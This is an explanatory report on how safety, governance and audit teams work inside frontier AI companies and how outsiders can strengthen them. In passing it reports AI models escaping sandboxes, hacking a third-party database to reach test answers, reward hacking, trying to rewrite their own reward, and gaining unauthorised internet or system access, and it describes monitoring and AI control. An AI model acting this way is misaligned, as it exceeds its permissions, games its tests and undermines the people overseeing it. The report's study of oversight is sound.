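# Strengthening safety teams inside AI companies, and setting their standards for security and publication

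## What safety and governance teams do, and why outsiders try to help them

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They employ people to find and reduce the dangers of these models. Safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, study how to make them act as intended, and build safeguards. Governance teams write and apply the company's rules on risk, release decisions and oversight.

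Outsiders take an interest in this work because its failures can affect people who have no dealings with the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that model versions unavailable to the public had escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and also held the answers to the test.

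### The kinds of team

Companies draw the boundaries differently, but most of the work falls under alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, information security or governance.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend, and to notice when it does not. They give much of their attention to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese account of Anthropic's work, reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Its researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed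 reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its confinement, attack internal systems and rewrite its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing comparable. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment, because it required the company's own training environments.

Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack on its own. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that under OpenAI's first framework, the Preparedness team scored each model from low to critical in several risk categories, once after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. A separate Safety Systems team focused on risks after deployment. Both functions still have their own heads, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists them among the people who may propose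 changes to it.

Safeguards teams build the filters, usage monitors and account controls meant to stop people from misusing a model. They also attack their own defences, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system built to find more ways past the company's biological-weapons filters than the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic compared the two over nearly five months and declared the goal met in October.

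Information security staff protect the company's systems, and above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the company's filters and monitors.

Governance staff produce most of the documents that outsiders get to read. A frontier safety policy sets out which model capabilities trigger which protective measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the danger its models pose and of the safeguards against it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, other staff look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve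 it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI is introducing them for its models but concedes that it will struggle to match the rigour of those industries. It calls them an "aspirational north star", The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

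Several teams often have to deal with the same incident. During tests disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

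### One model's path through a company

OpenAI's Astra shows where each team acts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI tightened many of these rules while it was still developing Astra.

**Training.** During research, security engineers confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also aimed to train its frontier models without live internet access. Monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert is serious, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier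 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from capability tests that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. It paused work on the model until the computing environments met a stricter standard. By September 1, further tests had confirmed the rating. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

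**Internal use.** Employees then begin to use the model for their own work. They can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same OpenAI document. The sandbox offers less protection at this stage, so the company relies on alignment and live monitoring. Internal use now carries risks of its own because models help to build their successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, and a model with that role could quietly corrupt the research meant to check it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore covers unreleased models and the review that precedes internal deployment.

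**Release.** Once people outside the company can use the model, safety depends much more on the safeguards team's filters and account controls. Management decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. With a major launch, the company publishes a system card, which gives test results and known limitations. David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's card, resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Robinson's view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

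### What the teams know, and whom they work for

One reason outsiders try to help these teams is that the teams hold information nobody else has. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays undisclosed.

The public can learn of safety problems long after they occur. Transformer estimates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that a model had got onto the internet and posted its own test results. Anthropic ran without its bioweapons filters on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the gap covered 133 million exchanges, and the public learned of it only when the company described it in its own risk report. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele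 de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, cites five people who say OpenAI staff took concerns about lax internal security to executives and the board before any outsider heard of them.

Safety teams also depend on an employer that gains from speed. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at the companies mean well, but market forces constantly press them to put speed before caution. Caution also adds expenses that managers can see in a budget. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and the company's stricter environments have delayed frontier research.

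Companies do sometimes give up training time for safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic threw away three days of training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. OpenAI's pause followed a public embarrassment, but Anthropic acted months before its own reported incidents, which suggests that safety staff can win even when outsiders aren't watching. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

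### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders have different things to give, and most of them can also refuse.

| Outsider | Can offer | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Grants for research, testing and training new specialists | Money for work that mainly serves the company |
| Independent researchers | New methods, replication, criticism | Their labour and collaboration |
| Evaluators | Tests and a public judgement from outside the company | Their name on a favourable report |
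| Governments | Secret threat information, testing, legal protection for staff | Contracts and, where the law allows, permission |
| Investors | Capital, votes, questions to management | Capital |
| Civil society groups | Draft standards, scrutiny, public pressure | Endorsement |

Some of these contributions cannot come from inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, so it needs governments for that. Outside evaluators provide a verdict from people the company does not employ. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators may see unreleased models, source code and training data where an assessment calls for it. Investors have a new source of information too. Mowshowitz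 notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the disclosure document that a US company submits before selling shares to the public.

It is less clear whether helping these teams is always good for the public. Irving points out that technical safety work inside a company also speeds up AI progress overall, because better-behaved models are more useful. Irving thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback in many cases, but found the tradeoff uncomfortable day to day. Funders and researchers who strengthen a safety team face the same tradeoff.

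### What counts as a safety standard

A safety standard is a stated practice that someone can check a developer's conduct against. The same practice, such as assessing a model before staff use it widely, can exist in several forms.

When a company carries out the assessment privately, outsiders cannot check it, and managers can drop it without notice. The practice becomes a standard for outsiders only when somebody publishes a description of it.

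A published commitment gives them something to hold the company to. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain kinds of risk significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. But the company calls its policy voluntary, and it can rewrite it. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future trust harder.

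An industry standard is a text that several companies adopt, often with an auditor to check that they follow it. OpenAI is already certified under ISO 27001, a general standard for information security. For frontier AI, it has called for international standards that would create agreed baselines for safeguards and "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

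A law applies even to companies that would rather not comply, though it may require less than a voluntary commitment. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it sets no minimum quality for those practices. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a mixed case, because it is voluntary but companies sign it to help show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

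### Why security and publication belong together

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists protecting model weights and sharing information as separate items among nine safety processes. In practice the two are hard to separate, because both affect who learns what. Security rules determine who can access the weights, code, logs and unfinished results, while a publication policy sets which research results the company releases, to whom, and after what review.

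Strict standards for security and for publication can each protect the public. A thief who copies a model before its developers have applied safeguards gets a model without them, a danger UK officials raised in 2023. A paper that explained how to get round a bioweapons filter would help people who want to make bioweapons.

Strict limits on publication can also spare a company awkward questions. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have legitimate reasons, including security, to keep training data confidential, but that confidentiality can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, raises the same problem. Anthropic may redact to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other reasons, and readers can't tell from the redaction itself which reason applied. The company therefore undertakes to disclose the existence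 of each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also lets Apollo disclose that OpenAI has refused an attestation. Legislation can allow secrecy too. California's lawmakers first planned to publish developers' regular reports on internal risk, but let developers file them privately after companies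 objected.

Security can also conflict with oversight inside the company. OpenAI's staff raised security worries, including about a shared code store where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. Closing off such a store removes a route for spies, but it also reduces the number of employees who might notice that another team has cut corners. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its policy by promising to give at least 200 employees the final, unredacted risk report.

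## Judging whether an internal safety team can do its job

Before outsiders try to help a safety team, they need to know what is holding it back. A grant or a new testing method may help a team that has real authority but too few engineers, but it does little for a team whose warnings managers can ignore.

A safety team's ability to do its job depends mostly on whether it can delay or stop a release, whom it reports to, what staff and computing power it has, how early it sees a model, and whether it has access to the board. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice undertake to assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking the most serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information.

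Outsiders should note the date of every document they rely on, because companies reorganise faster than they update their paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, compares nine AI companies and includes their answers to a survey. OpenAI's answer named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems and listed Preparedness among its teams. Heidecke's departure also became public in July, and by mid-August OpenAI was disputing a report that Preparedness no longer existed.

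### The five checks

**Power to delay or stop a release.** A frontier safety policy usually states who formally holds this power. It helps to identify who makes the final decision and whether anyone can overrule that person. Words such as "reviews" and "advises" may mean that the safety team has no veto, because executives can reject its advice. A record of delayed releases is stronger evidence than a policy, but a company may delay a launch because it lacks computing power or wants a better product, and then describe the delay as caution. The most convincing record would show that safety staff objected to a release, executives wanted to proceed, and the company delayed it, but companies have little reason to publish such a record.

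**Reporting line.** Staff announcements, leaked memos and press reports can help establish whether the people who assess a risk report to the executive whose launch they would delay. This can be unclear from job titles. Meta has a Director of Alignment and Risk, but the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the whole evaluation process and approves deployments, so a director who objected might be opposing their own boss. Meta's arrangement is still clearer than it was in 2025, when its framework left the decision to a leadership team without identifying the members, as the Future of Life Institute noted.

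Companies publish very little about how many staff or how much computing power their safety teams have. The institute's 2026 survey asked for the number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams but gave no numbers, Google DeepMind left the answer blank, and xAI did not return the survey. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more than 10 people, after reporting 20 to 30 in late 2025. The drop may not reflect a cut, because the earlier figure covered three teams, including one that does general post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), while the new figure covers a single "Safety Center".

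Figures for computing power also need careful reading. For instance, OpenAI's 20% estimate is for the computing power that monitoring requires, not the share of the company's computers that safety researchers can use.

**Early access to models.** A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can describe a problem but will struggle to fix it. System cards and risk reports help show how early the team had access if they give test dates, or at least show whether testing came before employees began using the model. They can still describe a slightly different model from the one released to the public. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them.

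**Route to the board.** A reviewer can check whether the board has a named committee, what reports it receives and whether it can reverse a decision. "Oversight" can mean approval beforehand or a briefing afterwards. In late 2025 the institute recorded that Anthropic's release decisions went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, before the company proceeded. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then share their decision with both bodies. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose greater risks.

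It also matters whether safety staff can reach the board without going through the executives they disagree with. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

The table gives the arrangements that the institute found in the five companies' published frameworks.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Board's part | Audit |
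|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of most decisions after approval | Outside review of procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on advice | A committee can reverse decisions | Independent audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" governance bodies, with no single role named | No risk committee named | None described |
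| Meta | Chief AI Officer | General oversight, with no stated power over releases | None described |
| xAI | Not defined | None described | None described |

A safeguard missing from a company's framework may still exist in practice. Google DeepMind's framework has no channel for employees to report concerns, but the company has an internal whistleblowing policy and shared it with the institute. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to an arrangement they can't see. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of its executives. The problem is more serious at xAI. Its framework allows it to release a model despite a worrying test result if the expected benefits outweigh the risk, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

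### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or moved the teams that study its most serious risks. In 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and later AGI Readiness, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities across most fields. Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated mission, ended in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, accusing the company of ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". Leike has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI, but only up to 2024, when he left.

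In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan notes that OpenAI had already placed its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

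The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

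In both accounts, specialists lead the work on each risk, but the accounts differ on whether a team still unites them. An outsider therefore learns little from the team's name, and should ask who combines the specialists' findings into one judgement about a model. That person would presumably be Jain, by OpenAI's account. The company's governance framework mentions a Head of Preparedness, but it can't settle the matter because OpenAI published it in May, before either change.

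The reorganisations are weaker evidence of neglect than a list of closed teams suggests, because nobody appears to have lost a job in the July changes and the work continued under other managers. But when teams move often, new managers have to learn what their predecessors knew, and outsiders lose track of who is responsible. The Financial Times also found that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

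### Integrated or separate?

OpenAI's changes are part of a wider debate about where safety staff should sit. Supporters of integration want them inside the teams that build the models, where they can see problems early and change the training. A central team may write careful assessments that the engineers never act on. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to engineers for this reason.

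Supporters of a separate team worry more about incentives. People whose success depends on a launch have an incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result as a pass. A separate team can object without holding up its own project, and regulators can later check whether it objected. When responsibility is spread across several product and research teams, each team may know about one danger without anyone considering all the dangers together.

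The events of summer 2026 give some support to both sides. The Hugging Face breakout happened before the reported end of Preparedness, so having a dedicated team did not prevent it. A few weeks after the merger, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Help Net Security reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese insisted that staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. An executive in charge of both research and safety can evidently delay research, and may do so faster than a safety chief who must first persuade the head of research.

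But this was an easy test of the merged structure. OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment, so Glaese's two responsibilities called for the same decision. A harder test would involve an ambiguous result, no publicity and a competitor about to launch. OpenAI has not published an example of such a case.

The two arguments are about different jobs. Staff who design safeguards need to work beside the engineers, so integration suits them. Staff who judge whether those safeguards are good enough should not answer to the person responsible for the launch date. Keeping the jobs apart is hard because few people have the necessary expertise. A company can still move people between the jobs if it makes them wait before assessing their own past work. Banking supervisors recommend such a cooling-off period for auditors.

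### How internal audit would work

A separate safety team still can't give the board an independent verdict on its own work. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies normally have an internal audit unit for this. The unit checks risk controls and reports to the board, independently of the people who run those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an AI developer could create such a unit.

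**Mandate and reporting line.** The company first gives its internal audit unit a charter to examine the company's governance, risk management and controls. A chief audit executive leads the unit and reports to the board or its audit committee. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their rewards should not depend on a model's development or release.

Auditors plan their work by studying the company and its risks, listing everything they could examine, and choosing priorities. The board approves the plan, which usually covers 12 months. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as decision rights. After a serious incident, auditors can return to the same area every few months, or do a rapid review that takes six to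 eight weeks and gives more limited assurance.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels: governance, system and model. Suppose auditors want to check a rule that no model may reach employees without a safety review. A governance-level audit would establish whether the right people made the decision to give employees access, and whether they had the right information. This level costs the least, and its findings stay valid longest. A system-level audit would check whether access controls kept employees out until the review was over, and whether monitoring produced usable alerts. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills for this. A model-level audit would examine whether the tests behind the decision measured the model's real abilities. That takes scarce specialists, and new ways of attacking a model quickly make the findings obsolete.

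A company that pays only for the cheapest level can get a false sense of safety. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

**Staffing.** The company can employ the auditors, hire them from outside or combine the two.

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
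|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company, and its secrets stay inside | Outsiders may distrust a company that checks itself |
| Combined | Outside specialists add expertise and credibility; employees can handle the most sensitive material | Harder to coordinate, and responsibility for findings can blur |
| Contracted out | Quick to set up, with experienced auditors who look independent | Requires the widest sharing of secrets; the firm may also sell the company other services |

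Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who is free to bring in specialists. As it grows, a company can change how much of its audit work it contracts out. The British bank Monzo, for example, contracted out its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Besides policies and organisation charts, auditors need interviews, incident records and internal test results to see whether staff follow the procedures. They also need logs, code and monitoring systems to verify what staff tell them. Each extra person with this access increases the risk of a leak. A company can reduce that risk by giving auditors different levels of access, letting them read sensitive material only in a controlled environment, and limiting how long and how much they can read.

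Internal audit reports go to the board, and the public may never see them. A developer could still publish the audit unit's charter, its reporting line, the subjects of its audits and the number of serious findings that managers have left unresolved. None of the five developers' frameworks describes an internal audit of safety decisions. Anthropic's annual outside review comes closest, but it covers compliance with procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

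### The checklist applied to OpenAI

**Power to stop.** OpenAI has shown that it can halt work. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 reports that it has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own shutdown mechanisms.

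It is much less clear who can insist on a halt when executives disagree. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group examines a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before release, then judges the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to end that power.

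The review gates that OpenAI described in November also apply earlier in a model's life, but the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so some models could pass a gate without the group seeing them. The 30-minute rule on monitoring alerts gives safety staff a firmer role, but it covers incidents and doesn't let them veto a launch.

On the available evidence, the reporting line is the weakest point. OpenAI's safety teams report to an executive who also runs research, and the company has not described any separate group that assesses models outside that line and can block a release.

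Outsiders can't judge the safety team's staff or computing power from OpenAI's publications. The company did tell the institute that it was still implementing its safety framework, more than a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind as fully implemented. These are the companies' own assessments, so OpenAI's answer may partly reflect greater candour.

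OpenAI has improved at giving safety testers early access to its models. In the survey, it said that outside safety tests on its latest model had finished only after broad internal use began. The new gates require a review before internal use, and OpenAI now also evaluates models for signs of misalignment during the research phase. In August, its testers identified Astra's possible Critical rating early enough in development for the company to change the training environment.

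The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, a stronger formal power than the institute found at the other four developers. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee has ever used it. Employees took worries about internal security to the board, according to Reuters reporting that Mediafax summarised, so at least an informal route exists. It is unclear from OpenAI's documents whether safety staff can take a disagreement about a release directly to the committee.

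California's lawsuit may eventually supply some of the missing evidence. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California wants a court to order safer testing and development. The state also seeks penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

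OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports on the incident, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

No court has ruled on the claims. The figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general of losing control of agents during testing, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Internal messages would be more useful than this count for judging the safety team, because they could show whether staff objected to the tests beforehand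 and who overruled them.

For now, OpenAI's most visible weakness is the independence of its safety staff, which more researchers or better tests would not fix. An outsider with influence over the company, such as an investor or a government customer, could ask it to name who can withhold approval at each review gate, send every internal-deployment decision to the Safety Advisory Group, and let the group take disagreements straight to the board committee. Funders and researchers have less influence over such rules. They would first need to ask the safety staff whether people, computing power or methods are in short supply.

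## Supplying people, research and money from outside

Outside help benefits the public only if it eventually changes what a developer does, such as how engineers train a model or when managers release it. A new employee may influence these decisions within months, but a university grant can take years to have any effect, and several other people have to act on the results first.

### How help reaches a decision

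Joining a safety team is the most direct way for researchers to get their findings used inside an AI company. The team's managers have to persuade the rest of the company, so the researchers don't depend on busy strangers reading a paper. But this helps only if the team has real authority. Companies may also steer recruits towards other work, during hiring or after a reorganisation.

Outsiders can train people for these jobs and recommend the best of them. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of routes into the field, calls MATS the largest technical safety programme. MATS participants spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor from a major AI company, and many later take jobs at such companies. By the end, the mentor can give a hiring manager far more information about a participant than a CV would.

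A training programme's high hiring rate may owe more to admissions than to training, since the programme may pick people who would have found such jobs anyway. Estimates cited by cleverhack put the acceptance rate at between 3% and 10% for the selective full-time programmes, and at about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants for Anthropic's Fellows Program.

Research has to go through more people before a developer uses it. An outsider typically develops a method on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Somebody at a developer then has to notice the method, reproduce it on the company's own model, and persuade the people who run training or releases to spend computing power on it. Developers did take up AI control, a set of methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, after the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered it.

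Much outside research stalls before that point, because the method fails on a larger model or the safety team has no time to try it. Outsiders also don't know which techniques a company already uses, so they may work on a problem the company has already solved. It helps to ask a safety team, before starting, what result would change its practice. *Let's have more partial insiders* suggests beginning with a small collaboration. For example, a researcher with promising results on open-weight models can ask a company to let them repeat the experiment on its closed ones. The essay also recommends becoming the known expert on a topic narrow enough for one organisation to cover, so that companies know whom to contact.

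Shared tools and tests save each company from building its own and make results easier to compare. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice acknowledge the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute online edition). But a company can run a shared test and publish the score without changing what it does. The test is more likely to affect a release if the company commits in advance to a score that triggers extra safeguards. The test's developers also have to keep updating it, since models improve and test questions leak into training data.

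Finally, outsiders can fund work that a company has little reason to pay for, such as theory with no link to its products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent teams should pursue ideas that don't fit any one developer's roadmap, partly because today's main methods may stop working as models advance. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created in 2025. The fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

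The fund covers subjects such as complexity theory, economics and cryptography, and much of this work has little direct bearing on release decisions. A funder who chooses more practical topics risks paying for something the company would have done itself. Company money also raises doubts about independence. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's money and says it has no influence over which projects receive grants. That is easier to believe because a government institute runs the selection, but researchers who hope for more company money may still hesitate to criticise the company.

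### Whether to work at a frontier developer

People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about whether to join the companies building it. The best-known guide to the question is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit surveyed experts, substantially revised its review in 2024, and concluded that "it's complicated".

The main argument for joining is that employees can do things outsiders can't. They have stronger models, more computing power and more information, and they work with the people who will have to follow any new safety process. Some safety jobs are also hard to fill because they require long experience and a detailed understanding of the technology and its risks. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable anywhere for people who suit them.

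Critics answer that joining a frontier developer helps it build dangerous systems sooner. 80,000 Hours agrees about the great majority of jobs there, including sales and fundraising. Safety research can have the same effect, as Irving acknowledges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but arguably sped up the whole field.

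80,000 Hours replies that much alignment research probably still reduces risk on balance, and advises against jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI progress. It adds that delay has risks too, because if computing power keeps growing while research slows, a later breakthrough could lead to much faster and more dangerous progress.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a harder line, arguing that no developer has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't substantially improve the odds. A researcher who does find something important may be bound by a strict agreement not to share it outside the company. The point about one more researcher is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to a researcher at a university. The point about plans is harder to answer, because a better safety team changes little if the company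 will build the system whatever the team finds.

80,000 Hours is unpersuaded by people who dismiss the harm because somebody else would take the job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they may do more harm than that candidate would. Someone who excuses the harm because another person would have caused it should discount the good they expect to do for the same reason.

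Employees can lose their independence too. Pay is high and often rewards staying, so people may remain after they think they should leave. They also pick up their colleagues' opinions, and a former employee who still owns shares may look biased to a government or an outside evaluator. Other institutions also lose the people who join companies. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging the most ethically motivated people to join companies had weakened academia as an independent critic and government adviser.

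The usual reply is that people can join and remain ready to leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first. Supporters of joining can point out that Coxon's time at the company gave the warning weight, while critics can point out that the competitive pressure remains.

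Safety work may also serve as publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI publicised its new fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing is awkward, but a five-month programme with mentors and a workspace must have been planned before the article appeared. Defenders add that companies could win goodwill more cheaply than by funding research on catastrophes most customers never think about. Still, a good programme can distract attention from a weak safety record.

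The case for joining an AI company depends largely on the job and the company. It is strongest for work such as securing model weights, which is useful even at a careless developer, and much weaker for jobs that mainly improve the product. Candidates for a safety post can use their interviews to find out how much authority the team has.

### What outsiders can do that employees cannot

Some people argue that outsiders will remain essential no matter how many good researchers the companies hire. One proponent guesses that the 500 most effective outsiders now do about twice as much as the leading developer to make AI go well. In the critical period before AI takes over most of the work, the proponent expects the top 500 outsiders to do only about half as much as the developer. By then, many outsiders will have joined companies, employees will have much better models and computing power, and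 the most urgent work will be putting safeguards in place.

By this account, employees of a careful company may be 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from its models, so people who want to help such a company should usually join it. The argument for staying outside mostly concerns less careful companies. The proponent imagines one with 10 to 30 safety-minded employees who control about 3% of its computing power. They would be too busy installing safeguards to invent new ones, so outsiders could develop those and hand them over. Outsiders could also do research that, if done inside the company, the rest of its staff might use to make its models more powerful.

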